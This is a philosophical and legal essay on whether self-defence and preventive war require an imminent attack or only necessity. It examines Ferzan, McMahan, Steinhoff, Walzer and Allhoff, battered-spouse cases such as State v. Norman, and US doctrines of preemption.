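Kimberly Kessler Ferzan's *Defending Imminence* (2004) discusses the usual example, which comes from another American legal scholar, Paul Robinson. A kidnapper locks a man up and announces that he will kill him in a week. When the kidnapper brings food each morning, the captive has a chance to kill him and escape. Robinson thought the captive need not wait for the kidnapper to stand over him with a knife, because he has to act early to save himself.

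Ferzan agrees about the captive but doesn't think the case counts against imminence. Kidnapping is itself an attack, and it is still going on each morning, so the captive is resisting something happening to him now. Jeff McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, calls this kind of answer only part of the truth. He argues that killing someone to escape two days of captivity would be disproportionate. If a person facing only two days of it may still kill a captor who plans a murder, the later threat must contribute to the justification. McMahan seems right about that, but his example still needs the captivity, because without it the example involves only someone who intends to do something terrible next week and has not yet done anything.

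### Self-defence as an answer to aggression

Ferzan asks what separates self-defence from other ways of saving oneself at someone else's expense. In 1884 an English court tried two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens. After about twenty days in a lifeboat with almost nothing to eat, they had killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, for food. They believed they would otherwise die, but the court refused to accept necessity as a defence to homicide. Ferzan imagines a version in which Parker blames Dudley for their situation and lunges at him with a knife, and here Dudley may kill him. In both versions Dudley needs to kill Parker to survive, and the only difference is what Parker did.

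The law treats the two kinds of killing differently in other ways. A person may kill any number of culpable attackers to save one life, but numbers matter a great deal when the people who would die are innocent. Someone who shoots an attacker owes the attacker's family no compensation, whereas in a Minnesota case of 1910, a shipowner who had reasonably kept his boat tied to a dock during a storm still owed the dock's owner for the damage.

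Ferzan argues that these distinctions disappear if necessity replaces imminence. The test in the Model Penal Code, an influential American draft criminal code, is whether force is "immediately necessary", and many scholars prefer that test. Ferzan imagines a man who is having an affair with his friend's wife. The friend is jealous, always carries a gun and draws faster. The man reasonably believes that the wife will confess sooner or later and that her husband will kill him on the spot. If he may act as early as effective defence requires, he may shoot his friend today, even though the friend knows nothing about the affair and wishes him no harm.

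The test also lets a defender risk killing someone who would never have attacked, in order to improve the defender's own chance of success. Suppose a man has a 30 per cent chance of attacking, and a strike against him today has a 70 per cent chance of success. Later, the chance of an attack will be 70 per cent, but a strike will have only a 30 per cent chance of success. A defender who considers only effectiveness will strike today, and in seven cases out of ten will strike someone who was never going to attack.

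Ferzan concludes that only the other person's aggression can create a right of self-defence, which necessity then limits. She calls imminence the "actus reus" of aggression, criminal law's term for the act that a crime requires in addition to a guilty mind. An intention to attack isn't enough, in her view, because it is hard to tell from a passing fancy, often depends on conditions, and can be dropped. Without an act that starts the conflict, nobody could say which of two armed rivals, such as India and Pakistan, was the defender.

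This is a good argument for requiring an act, but much less clearly one for requiring that the attack be near. Ferzan discusses a case in which two hikers are crossing a desert, both almost out of water. One has repeatedly tried to kill the other. He overtakes his victim, who has sprained an ankle, holds up a box of rat poison and vows to poison the next water hole after filling his own canteen. The injured hiker can stop him only now. Ferzan says that the injured hiker may kill him, because the attacker's stated intention, recent attempts and ability to carry out the threat already amount to aggression. She grants that the case shows imminence to be "sometimes too restrictive". So a defender may respond to aggression that has started even if the fatal step is still some way off.

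Her argument may also leave open whether prevention can be justified. Uwe Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and Imminence*, agrees with her that early force is not self-defence, but points out that she never asks whether it might have some other justification. Breaking a neighbour's gate to reach an attacker is also an act of self-preference, but it has a lesser-evil justification. Ferzan does mention, in a footnote, the argument that a small war now might avert a nuclear war later, but she would accept it only in cases of extreme necessity.

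The label of self-defence still matters, because a government that cannot claim it has to take into account the innocent people it will kill and may owe them compensation. In Ferzan's view, the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 was self-preference rather than self-defence, because Saddam Hussein had attacked his neighbours and his own citizens but had not aggressed against the United States.

### Whether preparation or conspiracy can be the act

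McMahan agrees with Ferzan that people must have done something to become liable to force. He argues that if an attack matters only as evidence that harm is coming, it can't support a sharp line. Even a man who is already attacking may be incompetent, or repent, or collapse with a kidney stone, while a threat that is weeks away may carry a greater expected harm. But McMahan also thinks that someone who is merely likely to commit a crime has done nothing to become liable, so force against that person would be unjust even if the forecast were excellent. He and Ferzan differ mainly over how much the target must have done.

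Criminal law draws the line between planning and acting in different places. The older common-law test for an attempted crime requires the offender to have come dangerously close to completing it. The Model Penal Code requires a "substantial step" that confirms the intention, which can come much earlier. Conspiracy laws go further and make some planning a crime in itself. McMahan relies on them in his Paralysis Case, in which a man plans in detail to murder a patient who will soon be unable to move. The planning is the first stage of a sequence meant to end in a killing, so it is evidence of the danger and also makes the man responsible for it.

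McMahan extends this to states, using the example of Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. An official Iraqi newspaper had said that the reactor was meant for use against "the Zionist enemy", and once it was running, Israel could not have bombed it without a catastrophic release of radioactive material. McMahan admits that Israel had no reason to expect a particular attack at a specific time, but thinks there is a very strong case that the strike was legitimate prevention. By contrast, George Fletcher, an American scholar of criminal law, called the reactor a potential threat, well below the threshold of an imminent attack, in FindLaw's *How Would the Bush Administration's Claims of Self-Defense* (2002).

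Conspiracy law supports McMahan less than he suggests. As Steinhoff notes, laws on attempt and conspiracy authorise punishment, not preventive killing. A court may send a conspirator to prison for years, but the police may not shoot him in his bed because they have found his plans. The law shows that planning can be a serious wrong, but it doesn't settle how much force planning makes someone liable to.

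McMahan goes further elsewhere, arguing that merely forming the intention to kill can make a person liable because it raises the victim's risk. Steinhoff replies that it may not even raise the risk, because some people hardly ever act on such intentions, and a few might be so shocked by their own thoughts that they become less dangerous.

Preparation can reasonably count as the required act when it is wrongful, aimed at a particular victim and part of the attack itself. Carrying poison to a water hole meets these conditions, but buying a knife doesn't, since most people who buy knives never attack anyone. Weapons programmes are harder to classify because states also build weapons to deter attacks, and a reactor looks much the same from outside whatever its owner's purpose.

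### Why necessity may not replace imminence

Steinhoff accepts that people may sometimes use force against a threat that is not imminent, but he denies that they may do so under the rules that govern self-defence. His argument starts with the meaning of "necessary".

Many writers hold that a defender must use the mildest means that would stop the attack. Steinhoff follows German law, under which a defender must choose the mildest of equally safe and effective means, but need not accept any extra risk for the attacker's benefit. Suppose that shooting a culpable attacker makes the victim practically certain to survive, while a taser gives a 99 per cent chance of survival. If morality required the taser, one innocent person would die for every hundred such attacks. But most people think a victim may kill a hundred culpable attackers if that is the only way to survive. Steinhoff asks why the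 victim may not then kill one attacker to remove a one per cent chance of dying.

He argues that this permission would be far too generous against people who are not yet attacking. Suppose Carl walks towards his victim shouting "Die, pig!" and draws a gun seven steps away. Shooting him is almost certain to work, and a taser would work nine times out of ten. Dave, by contrast, has bought a gun to murder someone in two weeks, and is now asleep. Killing him in bed is almost certain to work, and locking him up until the authorities arrive would work nine times out of ten. Steinhoff thinks that Carl's victim may shoot straight away, but that Dave's intended victim must try the milder option despite the added risk, at least if the difference in risk is small enough. He also thinks that Carl is not permitted to shoot back, but that Dave would be if he woke to find a gun at his head.

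If these judgements are right, the word "necessary" means different things in the two cases, and which meaning applies depends on whether an attack is ongoing or imminent. This is why Steinhoff says that necessity cannot replace imminence. Calling force necessary does not specify how much risk the defender had to accept to spare the other person. Necessity also does not imply imminence, since early force may occasionally be the only way to stop a distant threat.

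For threats that are not imminent, Steinhoff borrows a second justification from German law, "justifying defensive emergency". Anyone relying on it must consider milder means, even if they are somewhat less safe, and must meet a stricter test of proportionality. Steinhoff disagrees with the standard German commentaries by holding that the target may fight back. On this view, soldiers whose country suffers a preventive attack do nothing wrong by defending themselves, even if the attack was permissible.

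He justifies the double standard as a precaution. Frightened people make mistakes, and a strict rule about timing protects innocent people whom others might mistake for attackers. Someone drawing a gun rarely stops, but a person who has begun to plan a murder for next month has many chances to reconsider, and there is usually time to talk to him or call the police. The victim of an imminent attack also has no time for precise calculations, so it would be unfair to demand them.

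This defence is open to objection because it relies on what is usually true. Steinhoff made the chances of stopping Carl and Dave equal, but not the chances that they would go through with the killing. Most people probably judge Dave more gently, but that may be because he could still change his mind. In that case imminence is still a proxy, though for the likelihood of an attack rather than the necessity of force.

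Ezekiel Vergara argues in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention* that what matters is how certain an attack is. He compares a state with a five per cent chance of being attacked in three days to one with a 95 per cent chance of being attacked in ten years. Each can defend itself only by striking now. Vergara thinks force is wrong in the first case and reasonable in the second. The first case proves little, because an attack that will probably never happen is not imminent, so a defender of imminence can reject force there too.

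The second case is a problem for anyone who treats nearness as essential. Steinhoff would reply that real threats don't come with reliable probabilities, and that a rule can rest on what is true of most cases. This is convincing for a person with two seconds to decide. It's weaker for a government that has an intelligence service and months to think, although such governments also make mistakes. Dipert (2021) argues that the morality of both preemptive and preventive war depends on how well the evidence supports the claim of a threat. If that is right, imminence matters mainly because evidence is usually better when an attack is close.

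Steinhoff also concedes that in rare, extreme cases his emergency justification would permit the same force as self-defence. His account therefore makes preventive force harder to justify but doesn't forbid it.

### Walzer's "sufficient threat"

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer objects to preventive war because of the soldiers it kills. An army that is ready to invade serves an aggressive intention, but soldiers in a country that may become dangerous in ten years are only training, guarding a depot or waiting for leave. A state that attacks them will always face the charge that they were engaged in "entirely legitimate (non-threatening) activities".

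McMahan replies that this depends on what makes a soldier a legitimate target. If soldiers are legitimate targets only while they actively pose a threat, preventive war is unjust by definition. McMahan thinks people become legitimate targets by being responsible for an unjust threat, and that they can be responsible before an attack begins. But he grants that many soldiers who die in a preventive war would never have taken part in the later aggression, if only because armies replace their personnel quickly.

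Ordinary wars raise a further difficulty. Steinhoff points out that a soldier asleep 30 kilometres from the front is not attacking anyone, yet armies bomb barracks. Walzer can explain why the sleeping soldier is a target only by looking at what the army as a whole is doing, so he needs an account of when an army at rest has become a threat.

Walzer argues that a state may strike first when it faces a "sufficient threat". The other side must show a manifest intent to injure, it must have prepared actively enough to make that intent a positive danger, and waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, must greatly magnify the risk. Political leaders' boasts, insults and the usual build-up of an arms race don't qualify. Walzer requires current signs of hostility and actual preparation for war, rather than the past ambition and growing power that Vattel had looked to.

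He tests this on the Six-Day War, which he calls a clear case of legitimate anticipation. He thinks it unlikely that the Egyptians intended to start the war, since President Nasser would have counted it a great victory to keep the Straits of Tiran closed and his army on the border without fighting. But Egypt could keep its regular soldiers in Sinai indefinitely, whereas Israel had called up reservists and couldn't keep them in uniform for long, so it would have been open to attack whenever it suited Egypt. Fletcher also thinks Israel faced enough of a threat, but his reason is that he considers the Egyptian build-up an imminent attack.

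Walzer draws the line at sufficient threat rather than imminent attack, and he acknowledges that this departs from Webster. Israel's strike in 1967 was therefore prevention, though against a threat that was far advanced. Walzer does not call it that because he reserves the word for wars against distant dangers. His first two marks of a sufficient threat require hostile acts, much as Ferzan's account does, and his third is a version of the closing window. His test is looser than Schmitt's, which requires that the adversary has irrevocably committed itself to attacking.

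This looseness makes it harder for Walzer to maintain his charge about innocent soldiers. If Egypt probably did not mean to attack, many of the Egyptians who died on 5 June were doing little more than guarding their own side of a border. He could answer that they were helping to put Israel in danger, as Nasser intended. That is plausible for 1967, but a government could say something similar about almost any large hostile army on its frontier.

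### Police, courts and the lack of them between states

Another argument for the timing rule is based on the existence of the police. People who live under a working government leave the use of force to it, and in return it protects them. When an attack is imminent, the police can't arrive in time, so the individual regains the right to use force. Fletcher has defended this view, which has the merit of explaining why time should matter at all.

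Ferzan objects that this argument is only a more sophisticated argument from necessity. The police may fail to protect people for reasons other than a lack of time. They may not come when battered women call, and in McMahan's Paralysis Case they decide that the patient is deluded. Ferzan also quotes the legal scholar Benjamin Zipursky, who says that Fletcher has shown why people may use force when an attack is imminent, which hardly anyone doubts, but has said little about why they may not use it when no attack is imminent and nobody will help them. The argument seems to support a strong presumption in favour of calling the police, which gives way once they have clearly failed.

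A state threatened by another has no police to call, so Walzer infers that it may have to fight sooner than a citizen would. He compares it to someone in the Wild West whose enemy has announced that he will hunt him down, and thinks such a person may surely surprise his enemy first. The Security Council is the closest thing states have to a police force, but any permanent member can block it, and Ferzan thinks it is more political and less legitimate than a local police department. The argument therefore supports only a duty to take the evidence to the Council while there is time, and gives a state no reason to wait for an imminent attack once the Council has failed to act.

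However, a legal system provides impartial judges as well as police. A court hears both sides before anyone decides that a person is dangerous, while a government planning a first strike usually hears only its own. A state with no police to call on depends more on its own force, and it is more likely to use that force by mistake because there is no impartial judge either. Walzer gives much more weight to the lack of police, but Steinhoff's argument from precaution applies fully to the lack of a judge. *Risking aggression*, an essay on tolerating threats, takes the cautious side, arguing that a hostile state that has not yet attacked keeps its rights and that peace requires accepting some risk of suffering aggression.

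### Threats that have no aggressor yet

Some threats don't come from any identifiable person. A virus that may cause a pandemic in fifteen years has no intentions, and a war in 2050 may involve governments that don't exist yet. Ferzan discusses two people stuck in a cave with too little oxygen. Each threatens the other just by breathing, but she doesn't think either could kill the other in self-defence, because neither has committed aggression.

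If self-defence is a response to aggression, nobody can claim it against a future pandemic, however many people the disease might kill. Many preventive measures, such as stockpiling vaccines or monitoring sewage for new viruses, harm no one and so do not need that justification. But a measure that injures or endangers people needs a lesser-evil justification, because those people have done nothing to make themselves liable to harm.

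McMahan compares such cases to quarantine, in which the authorities protect the public by confining people who have done nothing wrong. His example is a child whose genes make him almost certain to become a killer. McMahan thinks confining such a person might be permissible but would still wrong him, so society would owe him compensation and might have to go to great lengths to give him a good life. A person in quarantine is at least a possible source of the danger, but someone whom a government puts at risk now to prevent a pandemic decades later may have no connection with the disease, which makes the harm harder to justify.

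## Why necessity might be enough without imminence

Someone under attack can only prevent harm that has not yet happened, whether from the next blow or from the present one. McMahan thinks this is part of what the word "defence" means, so in a clear sense all defence is preventive. In *Self-Defense*, Alexander (2011) similarly calls all self-defence "preemptive", using the word more broadly than usual, because it comes before the act it responds to. He adds that almost nobody has asked how good a defender's evidence has to be.

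If this is right, a man with a raised knife and a man with a plan for next month differ only in degree, since the harm each threatens is still in the future. The knife is much better evidence that harm is coming. On this evidential view, imminence does not matter in itself. Someone with equally good evidence of a distant attack, and no milder way to stop it, would have equally good grounds for using force.

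### The Paralysis Case

McMahan supports this view with the Paralysis Case. In about a week, an illness will leave a patient completely but temporarily paralysed. An old enemy, whom she has long suspected of being criminally insane, tells her that he will kill her while she is helpless. She later overhears him explaining the plan to an accomplice. She searches his house and finds a diary where he has worked out the plan in detail and written that the likelihood of capture and punishment does not deter him, and even attracts him.

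She foolishly leaves the diary behind and goes to the police. But the enemy used to be a psychiatrist, and he persuades the officers that her illness is giving her paranoid delusions. She can't hide, because only one hospital has the machines that will keep her alive. McMahan asks us to assume that she has no other options, such as hiring a bodyguard.

He thinks it is permissible for her to kill her enemy during that week, and most readers will probably agree. The attack is not imminent, but if she waits until it is, she will be unable to move. The enemy might still change his mind, but judging by the diary, this is unlikely.

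In his example, McMahan has to rule out one escape after another before killing becomes necessary. A real patient with a week to spare, for instance, would go back for the diary. McMahan would have had much less to rule out if the enemy had been standing over her bed.

He also lists three conditions under which, he says, many people feel a preventive war would be justified. First, there must be compelling evidence that a state or organisation will attack unjustly at some point. Second, it must be possible to remove the threat now, while defending against it later would be impossible, much less successful or likely to bring much greater losses. Third, peaceful means must have failed or look likely to fail.

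The second condition is weaker than it looks, because "more costly later" doesn't mean that acting now is less harmful. Suppose a strike today would kill 1,000 people, while waiting carries a one-in-ten chance of a war that would kill 5,000. The later war would kill five times as many people, but the expected harm from waiting is only 500 deaths. McMahan doesn't treat the three conditions as the whole test. He concludes that preventive war can be just in principle but very rarely in practice, partly because so few of the people it would kill are liable to be killed.

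### How imminence and necessity come apart

Most American states require a defender to show both that an attack was imminent and that force was necessary. In *Self-Defense Without Imminence*, Allhoff (2019) argues that necessity should be enough. If force is the only way to survive, also requiring imminence can only prevent people from saving themselves. He points out that either condition can hold without the other.

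An attack can be imminent even when force is unnecessary. In one Florida case, a taxi driver quarrelled with a drunk man he had driven home, and the man came at him with a knife. The driver was still at the wheel and could have driven away, but he shot the man dead. Florida law at the time required people to retreat if they could. The state soon passed a "stand your ground" law, under which Allhoff thinks the driver would have gone free. Nearly every state also lets people defend themselves in their own homes without retreating.

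Allhoff uses these rules to suggest that the law already treats necessity as optional, so it could treat imminence as optional too. This is the weaker part of his argument, because the Florida statute still requires a reasonable belief that deadly force is necessary, though it no longer counts flight as an alternative.

Force can also be necessary when no attack is imminent. Allhoff found no real cases of this, so he invented some. In Space Walk, Carl and Denise have each vowed to kill the other. Carl is making repairs outside a space station, and Denise is about to untether him. If she does, he will drift away and die when his life support runs out in two days. He can save himself only by shooting her first. In Errant Wanderer, a hiker's enemy is about to push him into a remote pit, where he would die of exposure about two days later. Allhoff thinks both victims are permitted to shoot.

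They surely may, but in both cases the attack is imminent and only the death is delayed. Allhoff grants this reading is reasonable, though he prefers to say the danger is the death itself. Few defenders of the imminence condition would require Carl to wait until his air ran low.

Two of Allhoff's other examples are more useful. In the first, a man locked in a cell has one bullet, and his enemy is leaving to fetch a crowd of friends who will kill him. He can stop her but could never stop the crowd. In the second, young recruits are training as terrorists at a camp. They will not attack for about ten years, but the camp breaks up tomorrow, and they will then disappear into American society as sleeper agents. A drone could destroy the camp tonight. Allhoff lists what might still prevent the attack, such as a change of heart, diplomacy or good police work, but he would allow the strike if we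 suppose that none of these will. The example shows that necessity without imminence is possible, but it depends on knowledge of the next ten years that no intelligence service has.

Allhoff first replies to Ferzan's case of the affair and the jealous friend by saying that killing the friend is unnecessary, since the man having the affair could move to another state or ask for police protection. But if killing him were necessary, Allhoff would allow it, because he finds it implausible that the man must sit and wait for death. In a footnote he also rejects the court's reasoning against Dudley and Stephens, the sailors who killed their cabin boy for food.

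This is consistent, but it gives Ferzan much of what she wanted. If necessity is enough, the person killed need not have done anything wrong. Adding McMahan's requirement that the target be responsible for the threat makes the evidential view much stronger. We can then conclude that the patient may kill her enemy, the man in the cell may shoot, and the jealous friend is safe, without a rule about how soon the attack will come.

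### "Immediately necessary" on "the present occasion"

The Model Penal Code comes close to this position. Section 3.04 allows force when a person believes it is "immediately necessary" for protection against unlawful force that someone else will use "on the present occasion". "Immediately" describes the defensive force. According to the official commentary, the drafters deliberately avoided requiring an imminent attack. The commentary's example, on which Allhoff's prison cell case is based, is an assailant who is leaving to summon reinforcements.

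However, "the present occasion" still sets a limit on time. It covers an assailant who will be back in an hour with his friends, but can hardly cover recruits who will attack in ten years. The Code therefore supports a looser rule about timing and does not rely on necessity alone.

How much looser the Model Penal Code's test is than an imminence requirement depends on how long "the present occasion" lasts. In a 1978 Nebraska case, a prisoner named Schroeder owed $3,000 in gambling debts to a violent cellmate, Riggs. Riggs threatened to sell the debt to other prisoners, who could collect it by rape, and one night said he might collect some of it himself while Schroeder slept. Schroeder lay awake for some hours, then stabbed the sleeping Riggs with a table knife. The majority saw no imminent assault and warned against legalising "preventive assaults" on the strength of threats. A dissenting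 judge treated the whole night as the present occasion, reasoning that nobody could expect Schroeder to stay awake every night waiting for the attack.

Allhoff thinks Schroeder's defence failed for a simpler reason, which is that he could have asked the warden for help. The prison had apparently ignored an earlier request for a transfer, but Allhoff says Schroeder should at least have tried again. He says the same about Ha, a fisherman in Alaska whose workmate had attacked him with a hammer and threatened to kill him. The next morning Ha went looking for the man and shot him in the back. The court said that inevitable harm is not the same as imminent harm, but it could equally have pointed out that Ha had not gone to the police.

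If necessity explains these rulings just as well, the imminence rule made no difference to their outcomes. Allhoff still sees a practical case for the rule, as a safeguard against people who are too quick to call force necessary. This concession matters because laws are written for frightened and biased people, few of whom will be in the position of the patient in the Paralysis Case.

### Killing a sleeping abuser

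The dispute has mattered most in the trials of women who killed violent partners. In June 1985, Judy Norman shot her husband in the back of the head while he slept. He had beaten her for about twenty years, burned her with cigarettes and forced her into prostitution. The evening before the killing, she told sheriff's deputies that he had been beating her all day. They said they needed a warrant to arrest him, and she said he would kill her if she had him arrested. They returned within an hour because she had taken a bottle of pills.

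The next day she told her husband she would have him committed for treatment. He answered that he would see them coming and cut her throat first. When she went to apply for welfare benefits, he followed her and made her go home. That evening, after he fell asleep, she took a crying grandchild to her mother's house and came back with a pistol.

The trial judge did not let the jury consider self-defence, and the jury convicted Norman of voluntary manslaughter. An appeal court ordered a new trial, reasoning that a jury could see her husband's sleep as "a momentary hiatus in a continuous reign of terror". In *State v. Norman* (1989), the North Carolina Supreme Court reversed that decision and upheld her six-year sentence. The majority said that harm she thought inevitable at some indefinite time was not imminent, and feared that a looser rule would make "homicidal self-help" a lawful solution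 to domestic abuse.

The judges defended imminence mainly as a guarantee of necessity, saying that it ensures people kill only as a last resort. They took their definition of imminent danger from a law dictionary that describes it partly as danger nobody can guard against by calling for help. This fits the evidential view well. But the fact that Norman's husband was asleep doesn't establish whether she had alternatives. The court said she had ample time and opportunity to use other means, yet by its own account she had tried several of them in two days. She had also left him before, and each time he had found her, brought her home and beaten her.

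The court had a better argument about the size of the threat. It found no evidence that he had ever come close to inflicting a life-threatening injury, so it treated her prediction that he would kill her as speculation. That is a reason to doubt that deadly force was proportionate, and it applies whether or not he was asleep.

Dropping the imminence rule would not automatically have acquitted her. Allhoff thinks a court could still reject her claim on the ground that she could have left, though he isn't sure that it should. But a judge could no longer have rejected the claim just because her husband was asleep, and the jury would have had to decide whether leaving would have kept her safe.

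Moriarty, in *While Dangers Gather*, cites US government statistics from the 1990s in which women separated from their husbands suffered violence at a rate of 128 per thousand, six times the rate for married women. These figures make it hard to assume that leaving is safe, though they don't prove that leaving causes the violence, since women with the most violent husbands may be the most likely to leave. She also cites research in which more than 73 per cent of women whose partners had assaulted them did not report it, most often because they thought the police could not help.

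Most women who kill abusive partners do so during an attack, according to Moriarty, and courts then usually admit evidence about the abuse. The courts have divided over the rest:

- A Pennsylvania court held in 1987 that the danger to a wife ended when her husband fell asleep, despite 22 years of abuse.
- The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals refused a claim of self-defence in 1997 from a woman whose husband had threatened to slit her open, because she drove to his house and shot him nearly five hours later.
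- A New Mexico court allowed the defence in 1986 to a woman whose husband was lying on the bed but awake.
- Washington's supreme court said in 1993 that a delay after the abuse does not necessarily make a fear of imminent harm unreasonable.

Pennsylvania and Texas both use the Model Penal Code's wording, so replacing the word "imminent" doesn't guarantee a more generous result.

Moriarty proposes a middle course. A woman could claim anticipatory self-defence if her partner had seriously abused her in the past, had said that he would kill or seriously assault her, and had either acted on the threat or been physically near her when he made it or soon after. She could also explain to the jury why she had not left or called the police. These conditions replace a test of timing with evidence about a particular man's conduct, which is close to McMahan's view. Moriarty borrowed the idea from international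 law, which she considers more flexible about timing. But she rejected the Bush administration's 2002 doctrine because it removed the link between threat and timing entirely.

### Why distance makes necessity harder to prove

Judy Norman had few alternatives, and she had tried some of them. A government that fears an attack in ten years has many more, and it must show that none of them would work. Suppose it could try sanctions, inspections, a negotiated deal, better defences and deterrence, and that each has a one-in-four chance of success. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one will work is about 76 per cent. So force is probably unnecessary, even though each alternative looks unpromising on its own. If only one alternative were left, there would be a 75 per cent chance that force was necessary.

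In practice, the chances are not independent. A regime determined to resist sanctions will probably resist inspections too, so the true figure would be lower than 76 per cent. But the general point still holds, and it explains why imminence is such good evidence of necessity, since most of the listed alternatives are no longer available when an attack is minutes away.

The further off an attack is, the harder it also is to know whether it will happen at all. McMahan says that preventive defence would have a very different moral and legal status if we had an "intentionometer", a device that infallibly detected other people's intentions and measured their strength. The diary in the Paralysis Case is nearly as good as such a device. A state's intentions are harder to detect, because many officials with different aims share power and some of them will have left office before the expected attack.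 And since the expected harm is smaller when an attack is less likely, weak evidence makes it harder to show that a war would be proportionate as well as necessary.

### Oakley's rereading of the Caroline

Thomas Oakley, a retired American military lawyer, wants international law to make necessity the test. He restated his case in the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026), which appeared on 7 April, the day before the ceasefire in the war with Iran. (The institute, at the US Military Academy at West Point, studies the law of war.) He argues that lawyers have misread Webster's letter about the Caroline by treating imminence as a precondition. On his reading, a state may use force in self-defence if it meets three conditions:

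- A state or other actor has threatened or committed an armed attack, or measures tantamount to one.
- Alternatives to force have failed or are impracticable.
- Competent intelligence indicates that an armed response is presently required to protect national security interests.

He interprets each condition fairly generously. A pattern of attacks through allied militias can meet the first, and the development of weapons that threaten another state's existence "begins to satisfy" it if the adversary has the intent and ability to use them. For the second, a record of broken agreements can show that more talks would be useless, even if the last round was recent. Intelligence about a specific attack can meet the third, but so can a "last chance" to prevent something much worse.

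This reading of Webster keeps "no choice of means" but largely drops "no moment for deliberation", since a government that has watched a weapons programme for years has had many moments to deliberate. "National security interests" is also much broader than anything Webster asked Britain to show. In his earlier article, Oakley derived it from Webster's remark that self-defence is necessary for the "preservation" of nations, though he admitted that preservation was then a concept without limits.

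Oakley's reading matters most when an adversary is building what he calls "strategic immunity", the point at which attacking it would be too dangerous and deterrence would shift catastrophically. This is the general form of the closing-window argument, and it applies even if the adversary's attack is years away. If imminence matters only because it shows that a defender can't wait, a closing window might show the same thing.

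### What would show that a window is closing

The claim that a window for action is closing contains several predictions, which need different kinds of evidence. Some are fairly easy to check, since inspectors can measure how fast a state enriches uranium and satellite images can show it digging a bunker. It is harder to say when force would stop working, because that depends on the defender's own weapons, which may also improve. The hardest prediction to check is that the adversary will attack once it is safe from attack itself, because that safety is just as useful to a government that only wants its enemies to leave it alone.

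A defender who misses the chance to strike loses only that option. Once a weapons site has moved under a mountain, bombing it may no longer work, but deterrence, bargaining and a change of government remain possible until the attack comes. To establish necessity, the defender must show that these would fail too. The patient in the Paralysis Case can show this because she can do nothing once she is paralysed, but a state that has missed its chance to bomb a reactor still has an army and allies.

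Oakley's own examples show how easily such claims go wrong. In 2020 he illustrated the "last chance" idea, which he took from the philosopher Henry Shue, by imagining credible intelligence in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and meant to pass them to terrorists. Iraq had no such weapons. He also discussed John Bolton, who argued in February 2018, shortly before becoming national security adviser, that the United States could lawfully strike North Korea first. Oakley thought hindsight had shown that a strike was unnecessary, because diplomacy led to high-level talks. But if the United States had attacked, nobody would have learned that talks were possible. And in early 2018 a lawyer could have made a respectable case for attacking under the conditions Oakley now proposes, because North Korea had made threats, abandoned agreements and tested missiles of intercontinental range.

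Without a requirement of imminence, a government might always say that its window for acting is closing. Oakley's first answer was that a state willing to invent a necessity could just as easily invent an imminent attack. This is true of liars, but most of the danger probably comes from governments that believe what they say. A government that claims an attack is imminent has to point to something happening now, such as troops moving or missiles being fuelled, and other states may be able to check whether it is. By contrast, almost any government with a growing rival can sincerely believe that its position will be worse in five years.

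He also relies on publicity. He now says that states owe a full public explanation covering all three conditions, in addition to the required report to the Security Council. This would help if governments gave the details. Others can challenge a claim that a named site will be beyond the reach of bombs by March, and if the site is still vulnerable after March, the next such claim deserves less trust. Israel called June 2025 the last chance to stop an Iranian bomb, then attacked again eight months later. It could fairly answer that the first strikes had gained more time, but in that case force had only postponed the problem. Governments also keep their best intelligence secret, and they usually explain themselves after they attack.

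Shue suggested a stronger check, requiring approval from other states before a preventive attack. Oakley doubts that states would accept this and points out that an imminent attack may leave no time to ask. But a state that justifies acting because its chance to prevent a threat is running out, rather than because an attack is imminent, will often have weeks or months to show its evidence to governments that don't share its fears.

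## Lowering the bar when the possible harm is catastrophic

A government that fears a nuclear attack may reply that such checks suit ordinary dangers but are too slow for this one. If a million people could die while it waits for good evidence, it seems reasonable for the government to act earlier, and on weaker evidence, than it would against a border raid. People reason this way in daily life when they leave the house at the first smell of gas but put off looking at a dripping tap.

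However, walking out of a house harms nobody, while a war kills people who may never have threatened anyone. Supporters of the argument therefore need to show that big dangers justify doing more harm to other people on less evidence, not just that they deserve early attention.

### The 2002 National Security Strategy

The Bush administration made the argument official policy in September 2002, a year after the attacks on New York and Washington. *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, the chapter on weapons of mass destruction in the White House's National Security Strategy, states that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction", so a larger threat gives a government a stronger reason to act early.

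The administration argued that the threat of retaliation had restrained Soviet leaders because they were cautious, whereas the leaders of "rogue states" were more willing to gamble with their people's lives. Terrorists who wanted to die and had no territory would be even harder to deter. Such enemies could also hide their weapons and use them without warning, so the "visible mobilization of armies" that lawyers traditionally looked for might never come.

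If an attack would come without visible warning, it makes little sense to wait for a warning, whether the attack would kill a hundred people or a million. But secrecy also makes mistakes more likely at either scale, since a well-hidden weapons programme looks much the same from outside as no programme.

The chapter defines rogue states by five attributes. These states brutalise their own people, disregard international law and threaten their neighbours, seek weapons of mass destruction, sponsor terrorism, and reject basic human values and hate the United States. Some of these attributes are evidence that a state might attack, but a government can brutalise its own people for decades without attacking anyone abroad.

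The administration said that it would not use force against every emerging threat, that nations should not use preemption as a pretext for aggression, and that it would improve its intelligence and consult its allies. But it did not say how likely an attack would have to be before it would use force. McMahan agrees with Ferzan that the administration claimed to adapt the idea of imminence but in fact denied that imminence matters. He also objects that the Strategy deals only with the concerns of the threatened state and leaves out what the target must have done to become liable to attack.

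### The one per cent doctrine

Vice President Dick Cheney had already gone further in private. In November 2001 the director of the CIA, George Tenet, briefed him on a meeting between Osama bin Laden and Pakistani nuclear scientists, held in Kandahar a few weeks before the September attacks. The journalist Ron Suskind described the briefing in a 2006 book and read the passage aloud on PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*. If there was a 1 per cent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, Cheney said, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response". He added: "It's not about our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence". (A preponderance of evidence, the usual standard in American civil trials, means that something is more likely than not.)

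In The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*, Suskind says that Cheney wanted a different way to think about "a low probability, high impact event", and that Cheney's rule made mere suspicion the standard. Taken literally, the rule is very permissive. A 1 per cent chance of an attack that would kill 10 million people has an expected harm of 100,000 deaths. Treating that chance as a certainty, as the rule does, raises the expected harm to 10 million deaths, so a government could justify a hundred times as much harm in response. The government would also have no reason to deal with a 90 per cent threat before a 1 per cent threat of the same size.

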